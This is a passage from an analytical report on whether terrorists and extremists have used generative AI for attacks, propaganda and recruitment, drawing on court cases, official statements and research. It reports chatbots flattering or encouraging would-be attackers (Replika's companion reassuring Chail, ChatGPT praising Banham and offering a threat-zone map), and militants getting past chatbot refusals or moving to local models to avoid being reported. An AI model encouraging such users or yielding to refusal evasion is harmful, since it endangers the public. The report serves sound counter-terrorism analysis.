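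It is less clear who these people were. The Hill's *FBI's Wray says AI has been used to amplify 'terrorist propaganda'* attributes the attempts to terrorist groups, but in the remark it quotes, Wray says "people", which could mean a lone extremist, an ordinary criminal or a teenager showing off. The quotation also doesn't show whether any of them got a correct answer. Chatbots were much weaker in 2023 and made a lot of mistakes, so even a reply may not have helped.

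About two weeks later, Tech Against Terrorism, which is backed by the UN's counter-terrorism directorate, published a more reassuring assessment. It found relatively little evidence that terrorists and violent extremists were using generative AI systematically, and said their use was "in its experimental phase". Wells (2024), in *The Next Paradigm-Shattering Threat*, notes that the organisation had fairly few examples, which showed AI being used to produce propaganda, such as posters from a media outlet aligned with al-Qaeda. He was not surprised that there were so few, since the tools had been widely available for only a short time.

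Tech Against Terrorism's finding deserves some weight, because the organisation exists to address terrorists' use of technology and had no obvious reason to play the problem down. But it could collect posters from extremist channels more easily than it could see people's conversations with a chatbot. Wray may therefore have been right that a few people had asked about explosives, and Tech Against Terrorism may also have been right that there was no systematic use.

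The US Department of Homeland Security published a report on hostile uses of generative AI in January 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations article shows that Farah Pandith took her example of the AI-generated Islamic State newsreader, another case of propaganda, from that report.

The examples these officials gave that a reader could look up all concerned propaganda or encouragement. Wray in 2023 and McCallum in 2025 and 2026 also talked about terrorists asking AI for help with an attack, but gave no example. This may only be because propaganda is public by nature and attack planning is secret. Still, the best-documented official examples are not evidence for McCallum's October 2026 claim.

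### Whether the statements support one another

Similar statements from several officials are stronger confirmation if each official found out separately. Five neighbours' reports of a burglary amount to one witness's account if four of them heard about it from the fifth.

Of the officials in this section, only Wray and McCallum said that people had already sought AI's help with weapons or attacks, and they may have been describing some of the same cases because their agencies work closely together. In his 2024 speech McCallum announced that counter-terrorism agencies from the other Five Eyes countries were now working with the British ones inside the MI5 and police operations centre in London. If an American AI company told the FBI that a man in Britain had asked its chatbot about explosives, the FBI would probably tell MI5, and both agencies could then truthfully say in public that they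 had seen such a case, though there was only one. Outsiders can't tell whether this has happened. The word "caught" in McCallum's 2026 statement makes it less likely that the statement rests only on American cases, which is another reason to prefer it to the 2025 version.

The overlap is easier to see among people who publish their work. Pandith took her example from the Department of Homeland Security. Stevenson and the GNET author both started from Hall's report. Hall's special adviser, Adam Hadley, founded Tech Against Terrorism, so Hall's views and that organisation's findings are not entirely independent. Few people specialise in terrorists' use of AI, so it is reasonable for them to draw on each other's work, but several of them making the same claim are not necessarily independent sources for it.

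Hall's forecasts also should not be counted as evidence. He said in 2024 that terrorists might use AI for reconnaissance, and McCallum said in 2025 that some were trying to. Hall's warning came true in a sense, but chatbots were so widely used that this was almost certain to happen.

Even with these reservations, the statements give each other some support. The FBI and MI5 run their own investigations in different countries, so they are unlikely to have been referring only to the same case. Both described people looking for help, and neither claimed much more. It is therefore reasonable to believe that people had made such attempts by 2023 and were still making them two years later.

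## Criminal cases in which a suspect used AI

Wray and McCallum gave no examples when they said that people had asked AI for help with attacks, but police, prosecutors and judges have described quite a few. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. It then sets out to analyse twelve.

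The ten cases in the table come from court papers, officials' statements and news reports. The first six are about methods of attack, and the other four are about something else, such as encouragement or writing a manifesto.

| Case | Person and motive | Did the authorities treat it as terrorism? | Help sought | What the AI is known to have answered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Soldier, 37, who wanted to give the country a "wake up call" | No trial, because he died | Information on explosives, ammunition and anonymous purchases | Public information with warnings, according to OpenAI | He shot himself; seven bystanders had injuries |
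| Palm Springs, May 2025 | Man, 25, who thought people should not be born without their consent | Yes | Information on explosives | Not known | He died; the bomb injured others and destroyed a clinic |
| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | Boy, 16, with a hatred of girls | No, attempted murder | Information on injuring people | Not known | Conviction, then psychiatric treatment instead of punishment |
| Singapore, March 2025 | Boy, 17, far right | Yes | Information on ammunition and 3D-printed guns | Not known | Detention without trial |
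| Vienna | Islamic State supporter, 18 | Partly | Information on explosives | Not known | Two-year sentence, with eight months to serve |
| Montreal, August 2026 | Teenager with an extremist ideology, police allege | Under investigation | Unspecified planning | Not known | Arrest |
| Windsor, December 2021 | Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, who wanted revenge for a colonial massacre | No, a Treason Act charge | Encouragement and company | Both encouragement and discouragement | Nine years' custody, starting in hospital |
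| Singapore, September 2024 | Boy, 17, Islamic State supporter | Yes | A pledge of allegiance and a manifesto | It wrote them | Two-year detention order |
| Bristol and Somalia, early 2025 | Mohamed Mohamoud, Islamic State supporter | Yes | Contact with Islamic State | Not known | Conviction in August 2026 |
| Basildon, March 2026 | Ben Banham, 38, who was preparing for a disaster | No, an explosives charge | Encouragement and advice | Praise for his attitude | On trial in September 2026; he admitted possession but denied intent to harm |

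None of the three British cases closely matches McCallum's statement, so he was probably referring to other people. Chail and Banham did not face terrorism charges, and Mohamoud wanted to join a group abroad rather than improve an attack.

### Methods of attack

Matthew Livelsberger, an American special forces soldier, shot himself outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025, an instant before his rented Tesla Cybertruck exploded. He had used ChatGPT on 27 December, the day before he rented the truck, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. Police said he asked it about explosives, ammunition, fireworks and buying things anonymously. CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* says he wanted to buy a phone anonymously, while Scripps News says it was a firearm. He may have asked about both.

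The local sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called this use of AI a "game changer". OpenAI replied in a statement printed by Scripps News that ChatGPT had given Livelsberger information already available on the internet, along with warnings. The company had an obvious interest in stressing that the information was public, but its admission that ChatGPT answered him is easier to believe because it was awkward for OpenAI.

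In the Las Vegas case, Livelsberger sought help from ChatGPT and it answered, but there is little sign that this made him more capable of carrying out the attack. Fortune (2025) described him as a highly decorated Green Beret who had deployed twice to Afghanistan, so he needed less help with weapons than almost anyone. ChatGPT may have saved him some time in his last few days. Nothing the police described suggests that he would have given up without it, though that is possible.

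Of the cases in the table, the Palm Springs bombing is the one in which an answer from AI could have mattered most, because building a large bomb takes more knowledge than stabbing someone, and this bomb exploded. Guy Edward Bartkus blew up a car outside a fertility clinic in the California city on 17 May 2025, killing himself and injuring others. According to the Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, records from an AI chat application show that Bartkus had researched explosives in January.

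But prosecutors say Bartkus also had human help. They accused Daniel Park, who shared his views, of sending him about 180 pounds of an explosive ingredient, staying at his house for two weeks and "running experiments" with him in the garage. Park sent the first shipments shortly before his visit, and Bartkus consulted the chatbot three days before Park arrived, so the two men may already have chosen their materials. Bartkus then had nearly four months to learn from Park, from the internet and from his own mistakes. The Justice Department did not reveal the chatbot's answers, so nobody outside the investigation can tell whether they taught him anything, let alone anything he would not have learned in the garage. All of this comes from a criminal complaint, which gives only the prosecution's side.

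Three days after that bombing, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at his school in Pirkkala, just after emailing a manifesto to a newspaper. *AI at the Centre* (Baumgartner, 2025) describes his deliberate choice of girls as a clear sign of misogyny. The claim that he used ChatGPT in particular comes from the manifesto, according to *Incident 1489* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. The police found firmer evidence that he used AI. He had made hundreds of searches with it, some about how to injure a person, according to MCAC's *School stabber convicted of three counts of attempted murder*, a news digest from an intelligence-sharing centre in Maryland, US.

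The boy's hundreds of searches suggest that he was preoccupied with violence, and someone who read them at the time might have been able to stop him. They are poor evidence that he needed AI, since stabbing an unsuspecting classmate takes very little research. A psychiatric evaluation later found that he had not understood what he was doing, which is a reason to be careful with anything he wrote about his methods, including his use of ChatGPT.

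Two other teenagers asked about weapons but did not carry out an attack. *Risk of self-radicalisation among vulnerable individuals* (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026), a parliamentary answer by the minister, K Shanmugam, describes one of them, a 17-year-old who had searched on a chatbot for instructions on ammunition and 3D-printed firearms. Singapore's Internal Security Department says he had taken steps towards attacking Muslims at mosques. Shanmugam did not say what the boy found. Singapore can detain people without trial under its Internal Security Act, so there was no hearing at which a defence lawyer could have asked about this.

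The other teenager lived in Vienna and discussed making and storing explosives with ChatGPT, according to the Austrian news site VOL.AT. A court convicted him of offences including belonging to a terrorist association, but acquitted him of training for terrorism. The presiding judge said there was "no evidence of the preparation of a specific crime". A conversation about explosives can be fantasy rather than part of a plan, but if MI5 had seen this one on a British suspect's phone, it might reasonably have counted him among those "seeking to exploit" AI.

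Police in Montreal arrested a teenager in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. According to ICCT, police alleged the use of AI "in the potential planning of an attack", which could range from asking about explosives to getting help with a timetable.

McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports that Tech Against Terrorism found that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell had used ChatGPT to research explosives before a deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. The table omits this claim because it comes from a research organisation, not the police or a court. If Indian investigators confirm it, it will matter more than any of the cases above, because the attackers were a group and their bomb killed people. Even then, the claim is that the cell used ChatGPT for research, which is narrower than the headline's claim that AI models provide "assistance"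 to attacks.

### Reconnaissance

McCallum named reconnaissance first, but it hardly appears in the public cases. Fortune reported that Livelsberger had asked ChatGPT about "explosive targets", a phrase that normally means a product people shoot at for practice rather than a place to attack.

Chail came slightly closer to using AI to plan an attack. He wrote in his journal that his chatbot had told him his target would be at a castle, but this was of little use because the target was the Queen. Hilliard (2023), in *R v Chail*, recorded that he did the rest himself. He searched the internet for the royal family's Christmas plans and the Queen's walking routes, took a train to Windsor and spent a day on the streets there.

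Muhammad Billal, an Islamic State supporter from Lancashire, did a lot of reconnaissance in 2024, apparently without AI. In the Central Criminal Court's *Rex v Muhammad Billal* (2026), the judge listed his many web searches for railway stations, places of worship, schools, nightclubs and a shopping centre, and said he had used an online map to look for military bases. The judge named several messaging apps but no chatbot. Billal later said he had not chosen a final location because he was still waiting for a gun. A chatbot could have given him a similar list of places more quickly, but he had already found many.

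Reconnaissance with AI may be hard to find because detectives, like AI companies, can easily overlook ordinary-looking questions. The gap in the public cases therefore doesn't contradict McCallum, but it leaves this half of his claim almost entirely dependent on his word. Several public cases resemble the other half.

### Encouragement, manifestos and contacts

Hall used Chail as his example of a chatbot influencing an attacker. The judge's sentencing remarks, which set out the events almost day by day, show that Chail had both the idea and the weapon before he began using the chatbot. Chail told a psychiatrist that he had conceived the plan to kill the Queen in early 2021, as revenge for the 1919 massacre at Amritsar. He applied for jobs with the military and the Ministry of Defence Police that he thought would bring him closer to her or give him useful training. He bought the crossbow on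 9 November. On 2 December he joined Replika, an app on which users create artificial companions, and made a companion called Sarai.

Sarai's replies over the next three weeks were mixed. When Chail asked whether he was mad or delusional, the chatbot said no. When he asked whether he could go after his target sooner than planned, it reassured him. One of the psychiatrists thought he had been particularly vulnerable to such encouragement because he was lonely, depressed and suicidal. Chail also believed that he and Sarai would be together after his death, and told the psychiatrist that this had been quite a big motive.

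But on 11 December the chatbot had told him that his purpose was to live. Chail told police that he remembered this in the castle grounds, realised he was not a killer, and walked up to an armed officer to give himself up. Hilliard accepted that this was why Chail abandoned the plan. The chatbot may therefore have made him more willing to go to Windsor and then helped to stop him when he got there. People who cite the case as an example of a chatbot encouraging an assassin usually leave out that it may also have helped to stop him.

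Chail pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act 1842, having an offensive weapon and making threats to kill. Prosecutors did not charge him with terrorism. He had written in his journal that he was an assassin and not a terrorist. His own description is hardly decisive, but the charges are consistent with it.

At Basildon Crown Court in September 2026, prosecutors showed jurors ChatGPT's replies to Ben Banham, an Essex supermarket manager. Most of the other cases include only the suspect's side of the conversation. Police had found a homemade explosive device and containers of gunpowder in Banham's flat. According to the news service Talker, he was stockpiling food in case society collapsed, and named the chatbot Prometheus because it gave him knowledge. When he said that some people thought he was paranoid, it replied, "You are paying attention in a world addicted to denial." It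 also offered to make a map of "threat zones and fallback areas for Basildon".

The prosecutor, Tessa Shroff, told the jury that Banham had accepted the chatbot's encouragement and ignored warnings from people close to him. This is a plausible way for AI to do harm, because ChatGPT kept agreeing with Banham when friends would have tired of his obsession and told him so. But it is different from what McCallum described. None of the replies that Talker reported was about how to make the device, and some told Banham to stay within the law. Banham denied that he meant to hurt anyone, and he was not on trial for terrorism. The judge warned jurors not to believe anything ChatGPT had said, including about UK law.

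Shanmugam said that the Singaporean teenager detained in September 2024 had used a chatbot to generate a pledge of allegiance to Islamic State and a manifesto for his attack. Singapore's Internal Security Department said in *Issuance of Order of Detention under the Internal Security Act* (2024) that he had planned a terrorist attack in Singapore and also wanted to travel to Syria. A manifesto can make an attack more influential afterwards, but it does not make the attack deadlier, and he could have written one himself. Another Singaporean, aged 14, drafted 21 pages of a manifesto in January 2026, and officials did not mention AI when they described it.

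Mohamoud, a security guard from Bristol, is the only person in the table whom a British jury has convicted of a terrorism offence. He flew to Somalia in January 2025 to join Islamic State. The prosecution said he could not find a guide there and used an AI bot to make contact, according to the BBC's *Man went to Somalia ‘in attempt to join Isis’*. MCAC's *UK Extremist convicted of preparing acts of terrorism* records that he never reached the group.

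It is unclear whether the bot was a chatbot like ChatGPT. Counter Terrorism Policing's *Islamist terrorist convicted of travelling to Somalia to join Daesh* (2026) describes a conversation on the messaging app Telegram in which Mohamoud asked for help to join the "Mujahedeen", but does not mention AI. Telegram has many automated accounts, also called bots, and some do little more than pass on messages. If Mohamoud wrote to one of those, saying that he "used AI" would be an overstatement. This is only a guess from two short accounts, which may describe different conversations.

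### Plotters who apparently did without AI

Comparing these cases with similar ones that didn't involve AI helps show what AI added. Billal, for example, was a teenager preparing an attack in 2024, when anybody could use a chatbot for free. He got information on knives, vehicles and arson from four issues of an Islamic State magazine. He found a gun dealer through a marketplace on Telegram, paid £660 in Bitcoin and later cancelled the order.

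When Billal decided to go to Somalia instead, he got help from people. One contact discussed routes with him. Another asked about his age, beliefs and whether he had relatives in the police, told him how to apply for an Ethiopian visa and change his appearance, and paid for the visa when Billal had trouble paying. ChatGPT could have explained the visa form, but it could not have paid the fee or vouched for him to Islamic State. Mohamoud had trouble finding a guide and failed at roughly the point where Billal's contacts were most useful.

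Singapore's Internal Security Department described three more cases for comparison in July 2026. According to its *Issuance of Orders of Detention under the Internal Security Act* (2026), all three teenagers had looked online for information on explosives, and two had learned about using knives from Islamic State videos. The department said that they had found ideas and know-how easily, but it did not mention chatbots. Looking online could include asking a chatbot, but the minister had told Parliament about two AI cases less than three months earlier, so officials had a reason to mention a third if they had found one.

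The 14-year-old faced obstacles that even perfect answers from a chatbot would not have removed. He wanted a gun but gave up because of Singapore's strict laws. He then considered a bomb but dropped the idea because he had no money for the materials and nowhere to build or test it. He finally picked out a kitchen knife and a penknife at home.

This does not apply to everyone. A plotter with money, space and patience may lack the knowledge that a chatbot could supply, and Bartkus, who had a garage full of chemicals, seems closer to that description than the 14-year-old does. But many of the attackers MI5 investigates are planning something much simpler than a bomb.

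### How many cases to expect anyway

Police would find AI on terrorists' phones even if it gave them no advantage, because so many people use it. In 2025 there were 255 terrorism-related arrests that did not concern Palestine Action. If we assume that half of the people arrested used chatbots, about 128 of them would be AI users. If only one in five did, there would be 51. Either number would make an alarming headline without implying that AI gave terrorists any advantage.

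Most of those people would have asked about recipes, football or homework, but someone who looks everything up on a chatbot will probably look up his crime there too. If one in ten of the 128 had done so, that would be about 13 people in one year in one country. ICCT found eleven or twelve plots on two continents in nearly two years. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the one in ten is hypothetical and arrests are not the same as plots. Still, ordinary habit could easily account for all the known cases, and the number will rise as more people use chatbots, even if the chatbots are no help.

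Testing whether AI helps suspects would require comparing those who used chatbots with those who did not. If 128 suspects used chatbots and 127 did not, and six people in each group ended up with a working weapon, there would be no sign that AI had helped. If 20 of the chatbot users and only six of the others had a working weapon, AI might be the reason, or the chatbot users might have been more determined and tried every tool they could find. A list such as ICCT's cannot show whether AI helped, because it includes only plots in which somebody used AI. Police forces could make a rough version of the comparison using the phones they already examine.

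### Cases the public does not see

Someone who thinks AI is already making terrorists more dangerous can fairly reply that the public sees only a small and unrepresentative selection of cases. MI5 and the police try to stop plots early, and when they stop one in its first week, no one learns whether the chatbot's advice would have worked. Cases that lead to a charge may take years to reach court, and until then the authorities withhold most of the evidence, as they have in Montreal.

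Even a completed prosecution may not reveal that a suspect used AI. Prosecutors present what they need to prove the charge. Four of the six charges against Billal were about the Islamic State magazines he had accessed, and prosecutors could prove those without establishing whether he had also used a chatbot. Suspects who plead guilty have no trial at which the evidence would come out. The judge in Billal's case made this point and gave a full account of the facts for that reason, but not every judge gives one. Suspects also delete data. Billal told a contact that he would delete everything from his phone before he travelled.

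In Mohamoud's case, the prosecution discussed the AI bot in open court, but the police didn't mention it when they announced the verdict. A search of police announcements for AI cases would therefore have missed the only British terrorism conviction in the table.

Police probably also keep the most important cases secret more often than the trivial ones, because they have more reason to keep quiet about accurate and dangerous help with a weapon than about a manifesto. The public cases may therefore make AI look less useful to attackers than it is.

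Plots that involve a chatbot are more likely than similar plots to become known outside the country where they happened. The chatbot is also likely to get more attention than other parts of the plot, such as an accomplice, a magazine or a kitchen knife. Several news organisations reported that Livelsberger had used ChatGPT, but hardly any would have run a headline saying he had used a search engine. Researchers collect cases that involve AI and have no reason to collect the rest.

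The known cases are too few to show how many plotters use AI, and too unusual to show how well it works for them. Cases that haven't been made public could well include one in which a chatbot's help was decisive, but could just as easily include many in which it refused to help. The police would have had little reason to announce either kind.

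## What extremists publish and say about AI

Extremists release videos and magazines, discuss AI in chat rooms and write guides to it for each other. Several research groups collect this material as it appears, so they can study how extremists use AI without waiting for a trial. Most of the material concerns propaganda, but McCallum talked in October 2026 about reconnaissance and methods of attack. Either he was describing something unusual or the published material is unrepresentative.

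### Where researchers look

Some researchers build archives of finished propaganda, as Tech Against Terrorism did in 2023 when it concluded that extremists were only experimenting with AI. Others follow channels and forums for months or years and record mentions of AI.

Much of the evidence about Islamic State supporters comes from one server, called TechHaven. It runs on Rocket.Chat, messaging software that people can install on their own machines, so no social media company can delete the posts. Bolpagni and Fisher (2026), in *Navigating Beyond the Digital Safe Haven*, counted 561 rooms and 12,349 users there on 30 March 2026. Some of those users are presumably researchers and police officers. Bolpagni and Fisher found no official Islamic State media outlets active on the server, so it is a better guide to supporters' activity than to the organisation's.

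Several of the studies below rely on this server, and Bolpagni worked on two of them. Where their findings agree, it may only be because they cover the same people.

### AI-made propaganda

*Weapons of Mass Hate Dissemination*, which GNET published in February 2024, was one of the earliest studies of the far right. According to CREST, an ICCT study in October 2024 described far-right users on Reddit, Telegram, X and 4chan who advised each other on making hateful but lawful AI content that moderators would miss. Both studies were about spreading a message.

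The best-known jihadist example is a 92-second video that appeared four days after Islamic State attacked a Moscow concert hall in March 2024. In it, a newsreader in a helmet and fatigues defended the attack. The Washington Post (2024), using material from the monitoring group SITE, reported that Islamic State supporters had generated the newsreader with AI for a programme called News Harvest, and had then released new episodes almost every week.

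*AI-Powered Jihadist News Broadcasts* (Borgonovo, 2024) examines what appears to be the same series, five videos that one user posted on the Rocket.Chat server between 26 March and 1 May. The user created the presenter with one AI tool and the voice with a second, then matched the lips to the voice with a third. The script came from official Islamic State statements, not from AI. The user chose the pictures carelessly. Some dated from 2017, and a report about Nigeria used a picture from Mozambique. The user had cropped out captions that would have revealed this.

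Other supporters liked the videos anyway, and one asked for an English version. Another worried that an artificial human face was sinful and persuaded the maker to blur it.

Later accounts sometimes overstate the importance of the people behind such videos. CREST calls News Harvest Islamic State's media division, although the Washington Post attributed it to supporters. Sources also disagree about who made the AI-generated bulletins that claimed attacks in Afghanistan in May 2024. Bolpagni's *AI-powered Translation* (2025) attributes them to Islamic State Khorasan Province, the group's Afghan branch, while Broekaert and Clarke's *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* attributes them to one of its supporters. A supporter's use of AI is much weaker evidence of a change in terrorism than a decision by the organisation to use it would be.

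AI-generated newsreaders did not become common in extremist propaganda. Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, found that extremists still made most of their propaganda with ordinary audio, video and image tools. He saw little evidence that the amount of material online had surged or that AI-made propaganda appealed to people more. These findings count against predictions from 2023 and 2024 that AI would flood the internet with terrorist content, though they describe the position in September 2025 and the tools have improved since.

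Wells thought AI-generated propaganda was more common on the far right, but even there he cites a study that found it in only about 2 percent of posts on X by a range of British far-right groups and personalities between January and May 2025. Researchers usually report the AI content they found without saying how much other content they looked through, so this figure is more informative than most. The true share may be somewhat higher, since AI-written text is hard to recognise.

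A small share of posts can still reach a lot of people. Less than three hours after the Southport murders in July 2024, an account on X shared an AI-generated image of men with knives outside Parliament beside a crying child. CREST reports that it got about 900,000 views. The image could have frightened or angered people, but it contained nothing that would help anyone plan an attack.

Translation is probably a more valuable use of AI, though a less dramatic one. In May 2025 a user of the Rocket.Chat server shared an Arabic recording of an Islamic State editorial with English subtitles made with Whisper, OpenAI's free speech-recognition model. Bolpagni notes that another supporter praised the translation the same day. Asia Times cites the United Nations as saying that al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's affiliate in Somalia, also used AI to translate its messages.

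AI translation removes an obstacle for a group with few translators. But Bolpagni also observed that social media companies remove Islamic State material in English more often than material in Arabic, so a video translated into English may reach more people but be taken down sooner. Broekaert and Clarke found little evidence that AI-made or AI-translated propaganda had won the group bigger audiences or more recruits. They add, correctly, that even a handful of extra recruits could have lethal results, but such a small increase would be very hard to detect.

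### Personalised material and chatbots that persuade

McCallum said AI can produce radicalising material tailored to the individual. What extremists have published so far contains few signs of this. Broekaert and Clarke think it highly likely that Islamic State will use AI and personal data to aim messages at very small groups of people, including those it might recruit or coerce. They note that the group already adapts its propaganda to local grievances, and that studies have found tailored political messages to be effective.

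These are reasonable grounds for a forecast, but persuading someone to prefer a candidate is much easier than persuading them to join a terrorist group. Wells found little evidence that extremists were using AI to reach new kinds of people more effectively. Personalised messages would be harder for researchers to find than a public video, particularly if sent in a private chat.

Extremists could also build chatbots to persuade people. The clearest examples come from outside terrorist organisations. CREST mentions a chatbot on Gab, a social network popular with the far right, that generated Holocaust denial. *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms* (Neves, 2026) describes "Freemanbot", which gives legal advice to sovereign citizens, who believe that ordinary laws do not bind them. Neves fears that bad advice will put its users in conflict with the courts and deepen their sense of grievance. That could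 make somebody more extreme even if the chatbot never mentions violence.

Islamic State has used automated accounts on Telegram for years, but according to Broekaert and Clarke, many follow fixed rules and involve no AI. Jonathan Hall treated a terrorist chatbot as something to expect when he spoke to Politico in 2026. Harici quotes him as asking, "if you can build a terrorist website, why wouldn't you build a terrorist chatbot?" One reason not to is that a chatbot generates its own replies and may get the doctrine wrong, whereas a website only displays what its owner wrote.

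### Guides to AI

Extremists' advice to each other about AI has become much more enthusiastic. In August 2023 the Qimam Electronic Foundation, an unofficial pro-Islamic State outlet that writes about technology, published an article on using ChatGPT safely that took no position on whether a good Muslim should use it. Asia Times reports that an al-Qaeda-linked group released a guide called "Amazing Ways to Use AI-Powered Chatbots" in 2024. Between April and September 2025 Qimam published a series of articles on AI, which Alice, an AI security company, followed in Arabic, English and Bengali.

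The Khorasan branch went furthest in June 2025, when its English-language magazine, *Voice of Khorasan*, declared AI a personal religious duty for every Muslim. The magazine soon withdrew that claim as a mistake. Broekaert and Clarke note that some researchers attribute the withdrawal to ridicule from other jihadist groups. The rest of the article stayed in circulation, and the next issue also covered AI.

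Broekaert and Clarke thought both articles showed a shallow understanding of the technology. Detection software classed one passage, which urged readers to adopt AI, as entirely AI-generated. The suggested uses included translation, media campaigns and thinking up ideas for a modest fashion business. Neither article discussed planning an attack.

The articles appeared in a bulletin called *Light of Darkness*, which Nunez-Guerra (2025), in a paper of the same name, describes as technical guidance for the group's own members more than propaganda for outsiders. If the Khorasan branch had worked out how to use chatbots in attacks, the bulletin would have been a natural place to tell supporters. But the branch knows that police and researchers also read the bulletin, so it had a good reason to omit such advice.

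By 2026 some supporters were teaching each other about AI, a more organised effort than the scattered experiments of 2023. Neves found Telegram channels where jihadists posted serial lessons on AI, encryption and surveillance. Sovereign citizens were sharing prompts and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions, as students and small businesses also do.

### Talk of attacks

Supporters began to discuss AI in connection with their violent aims almost as soon as ChatGPT was released. On 6 December 2022, a week after the release, a regular user of the Rocket.Chat server said that he had asked ChatGPT how to "establish the Caliphate", and posted its supposed reply. According to CREST, he called ChatGPT "smarter than most activists". The answer was probably vague, and his praise does not show that anyone could have acted on it.

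More recent conversations are more specific. Broekaert and Clarke saw users of the server trying various chatbots for information on explosives and help with cyber attacks, but could not tell whether any had succeeded. In another discussion, people suggested that AI might write code for a drone, but they shared no code. Broekaert and Clarke concluded that supporters in these rooms talked about using AI in attacks more than they demonstrated that they could.

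In January 2026 the Counter Extremism Project, which monitors extremist content, reported that a user of a pro-Islamic State chat had allegedly asked an "uncensored AI" for information on explosives. Agenda Digitale's *The risks of "uncensored" AI in the hands of terrorists* (2026) used the case to reopen a debate about decentralised platforms. The user's post, if genuine, is evidence of an attempt to get this information, but people in such chats want to impress each other, and anybody can make up a conversation with a chatbot.

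Some of what extremists say about AI is plainly fantasy. HSToday's *The Urgent Need for a Task Force to Confront the Rapid Proliferation*, an article on jihadists' use of AI, quotes a man who wanted to use AI to destroy the satellites of the United States and its allies.

Neves lists attack planning as extremists' most recent use of AI, after translation and propaganda, but none of the extremist examples he describes in detail is an attack plan. One comes close to reconnaissance. Neves found people advertising an AI tool on the Telegram channels of violent networks that also blackmail and harass people. The tool could supposedly "dox in seconds", meaning find someone's private details for others to publish. Somebody planning to attack a particular person would want the same information. The sellers had an obvious reason to exaggerate what the tool could do, and Neves does not report that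 anyone used it to prepare an attack.

Supporters' published conversations otherwise contain as little about reconnaissance as the criminal cases do. Broekaert and Clarke mention that the man who drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025 used smart glasses to survey the area beforehand, but they do not say he used a chatbot.

### How much of the record concerns planning

| Study | What the researchers looked at | Period | Size | What it contains about planning attacks |
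|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borgonovo | One user's videos on the Rocket.Chat server | March to May 2024 | Five videos | Nothing |
| Bolpagni | A subtitled video and a history of earlier cases | 2023 to May 2025 | Seven cases | Nothing |
| Wells | Published examples from jihadists and the far right | About three years to September 2025 | Selected examples | Three incidents, which became known after the event |
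| MEMRI | Jihadists' statements, writings and media | 2022 to 2025 | A 117-page report | Listed as one use among many |
| Neves | Channels and forums of several ideologies | To June 2026 | Selected examples | Listed as the newest use |
| Broekaert and Clarke | Islamic State publications and supporters' chats | 2023 to April 2026 | Selected examples | A few discussions |

MEMRI, the Middle East Media Research Institute, monitors and translates jihadist material. Its announcement of the study in the table mentions planning attacks and claiming responsibility for them, but most of the items it lists are audio files, posters and videos. MEMRI was campaigning for the US government to give the subject more attention, so it had no reason to leave out striking examples of attack planning.

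Nobody has reliably measured what percentage of extremists' AI use is for propaganda, but propaganda clearly dominates. Broekaert and Clarke, who looked for both propaganda and attack planning, say that propaganda and radicalisation have been the main uses and that they could find only a few discussions of planning. This is partly because of what researchers chose to study. Broekaert and Webber (2025) observe in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* that much of the research has concentrated on tools that generate content.

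The main explanation is that propagandists, unlike plotters, want an audience. Suppose ten supporters use AI. Five make a poster each and post it in 20 channels, and the other five ask a chatbot about an attack and tell nobody. Researchers who collect everything from those channels will find 100 propaganda posts and none about planning, although equal numbers of supporters used AI for each.

MI5's information is skewed the opposite way. It investigates people it suspects of dangerous activity and can see private messages and seized devices, so it will come across planning more often than a researcher who reads public channels, and it has less reason to count posters. An archive full of propaganda is compatible with McCallum's emphasis on reconnaissance and attack methods, but it does little to confirm what he said, especially about reconnaissance.

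### What former members of Boko Haram described

A study from Nigeria shows how much researchers can miss when they rely on public material. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher, held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram. They told her that both main factions had set up specialist AI units. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools, so they passed questions to these units, which consulted chatbots and sent back advice. Foreign jihadists had come to the camps to train commanders, once in a session for 30 to 50 people.

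The former members said that AI had helped with weapons, tactics and reviews of past attacks. One said they had learned from AI that it sometimes made sense to send 20 fighters instead of 200. Others described more powerful explosives. They said that chatbots refused some requests, but that trained users could get round the refusals.

Outsiders could see little of this. A GNET article described African terrorist groups' use of AI as "emerging, with little sophistication". Boko Haram's propaganda made the group look far behind in its use of AI.

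Juelich's findings come closer to evidence of uplift than any of the criminal cases, because her interviewees described answers the group had used and results they thought were better. But she did not measure how much AI had improved the group's abilities, and she does not claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. The foreign trainers may have taught the commanders other useful things at the same time. Former members may also misremember or exaggerate. ADF Magazine says they were last involved with the groups in 2024, but HSToday reports them describing training that continued until 2025, so some of the later accounts may be second-hand.

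The study is also a poor guide to what a lone attacker in Britain could do, because Boko Haram has camps, weapons, experienced fighters and people whose job is to question chatbots. A teenager with a kitchen knife has none of these but needs less advice. Rueben Dass, a researcher in Singapore, told DW that lone attackers who once got support from planners in conflict zones had "to a certain extent" moved to chatbots such as ChatGPT.

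### Fear of being reported

According to Juelich's interviewees, Boko Haram used hosted chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Many Islamic State supporters are warier of these chatbots. Qimam's 2023 article was mainly about protecting the user's identity, and the guide it shared in April 2025 also dealt with privacy. *Voice of Khorasan* tells supporters to use chatbots for research and propaganda but not to give them information that could expose them as supporters, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

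Broekaert and Clarke found a user on the Rocket.Chat server recommending open-weight models that run on a person's own computer, because AI companies "may report you to the feds". He complained that some of these models still refused to answer questions about bombs. Another user recommended them for privacy and said that one had written flawless code for him.

This fear probably deters some people from using AI to plan attacks, and it may lead others to use weaker models than those companies host. It also limits what investigators can learn from AI companies. A supporter who follows the advice will use a hosted chatbot for nothing more incriminating than translation, and will ask about explosives only on a model whose developer cannot see the question.

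## What AI companies' records show

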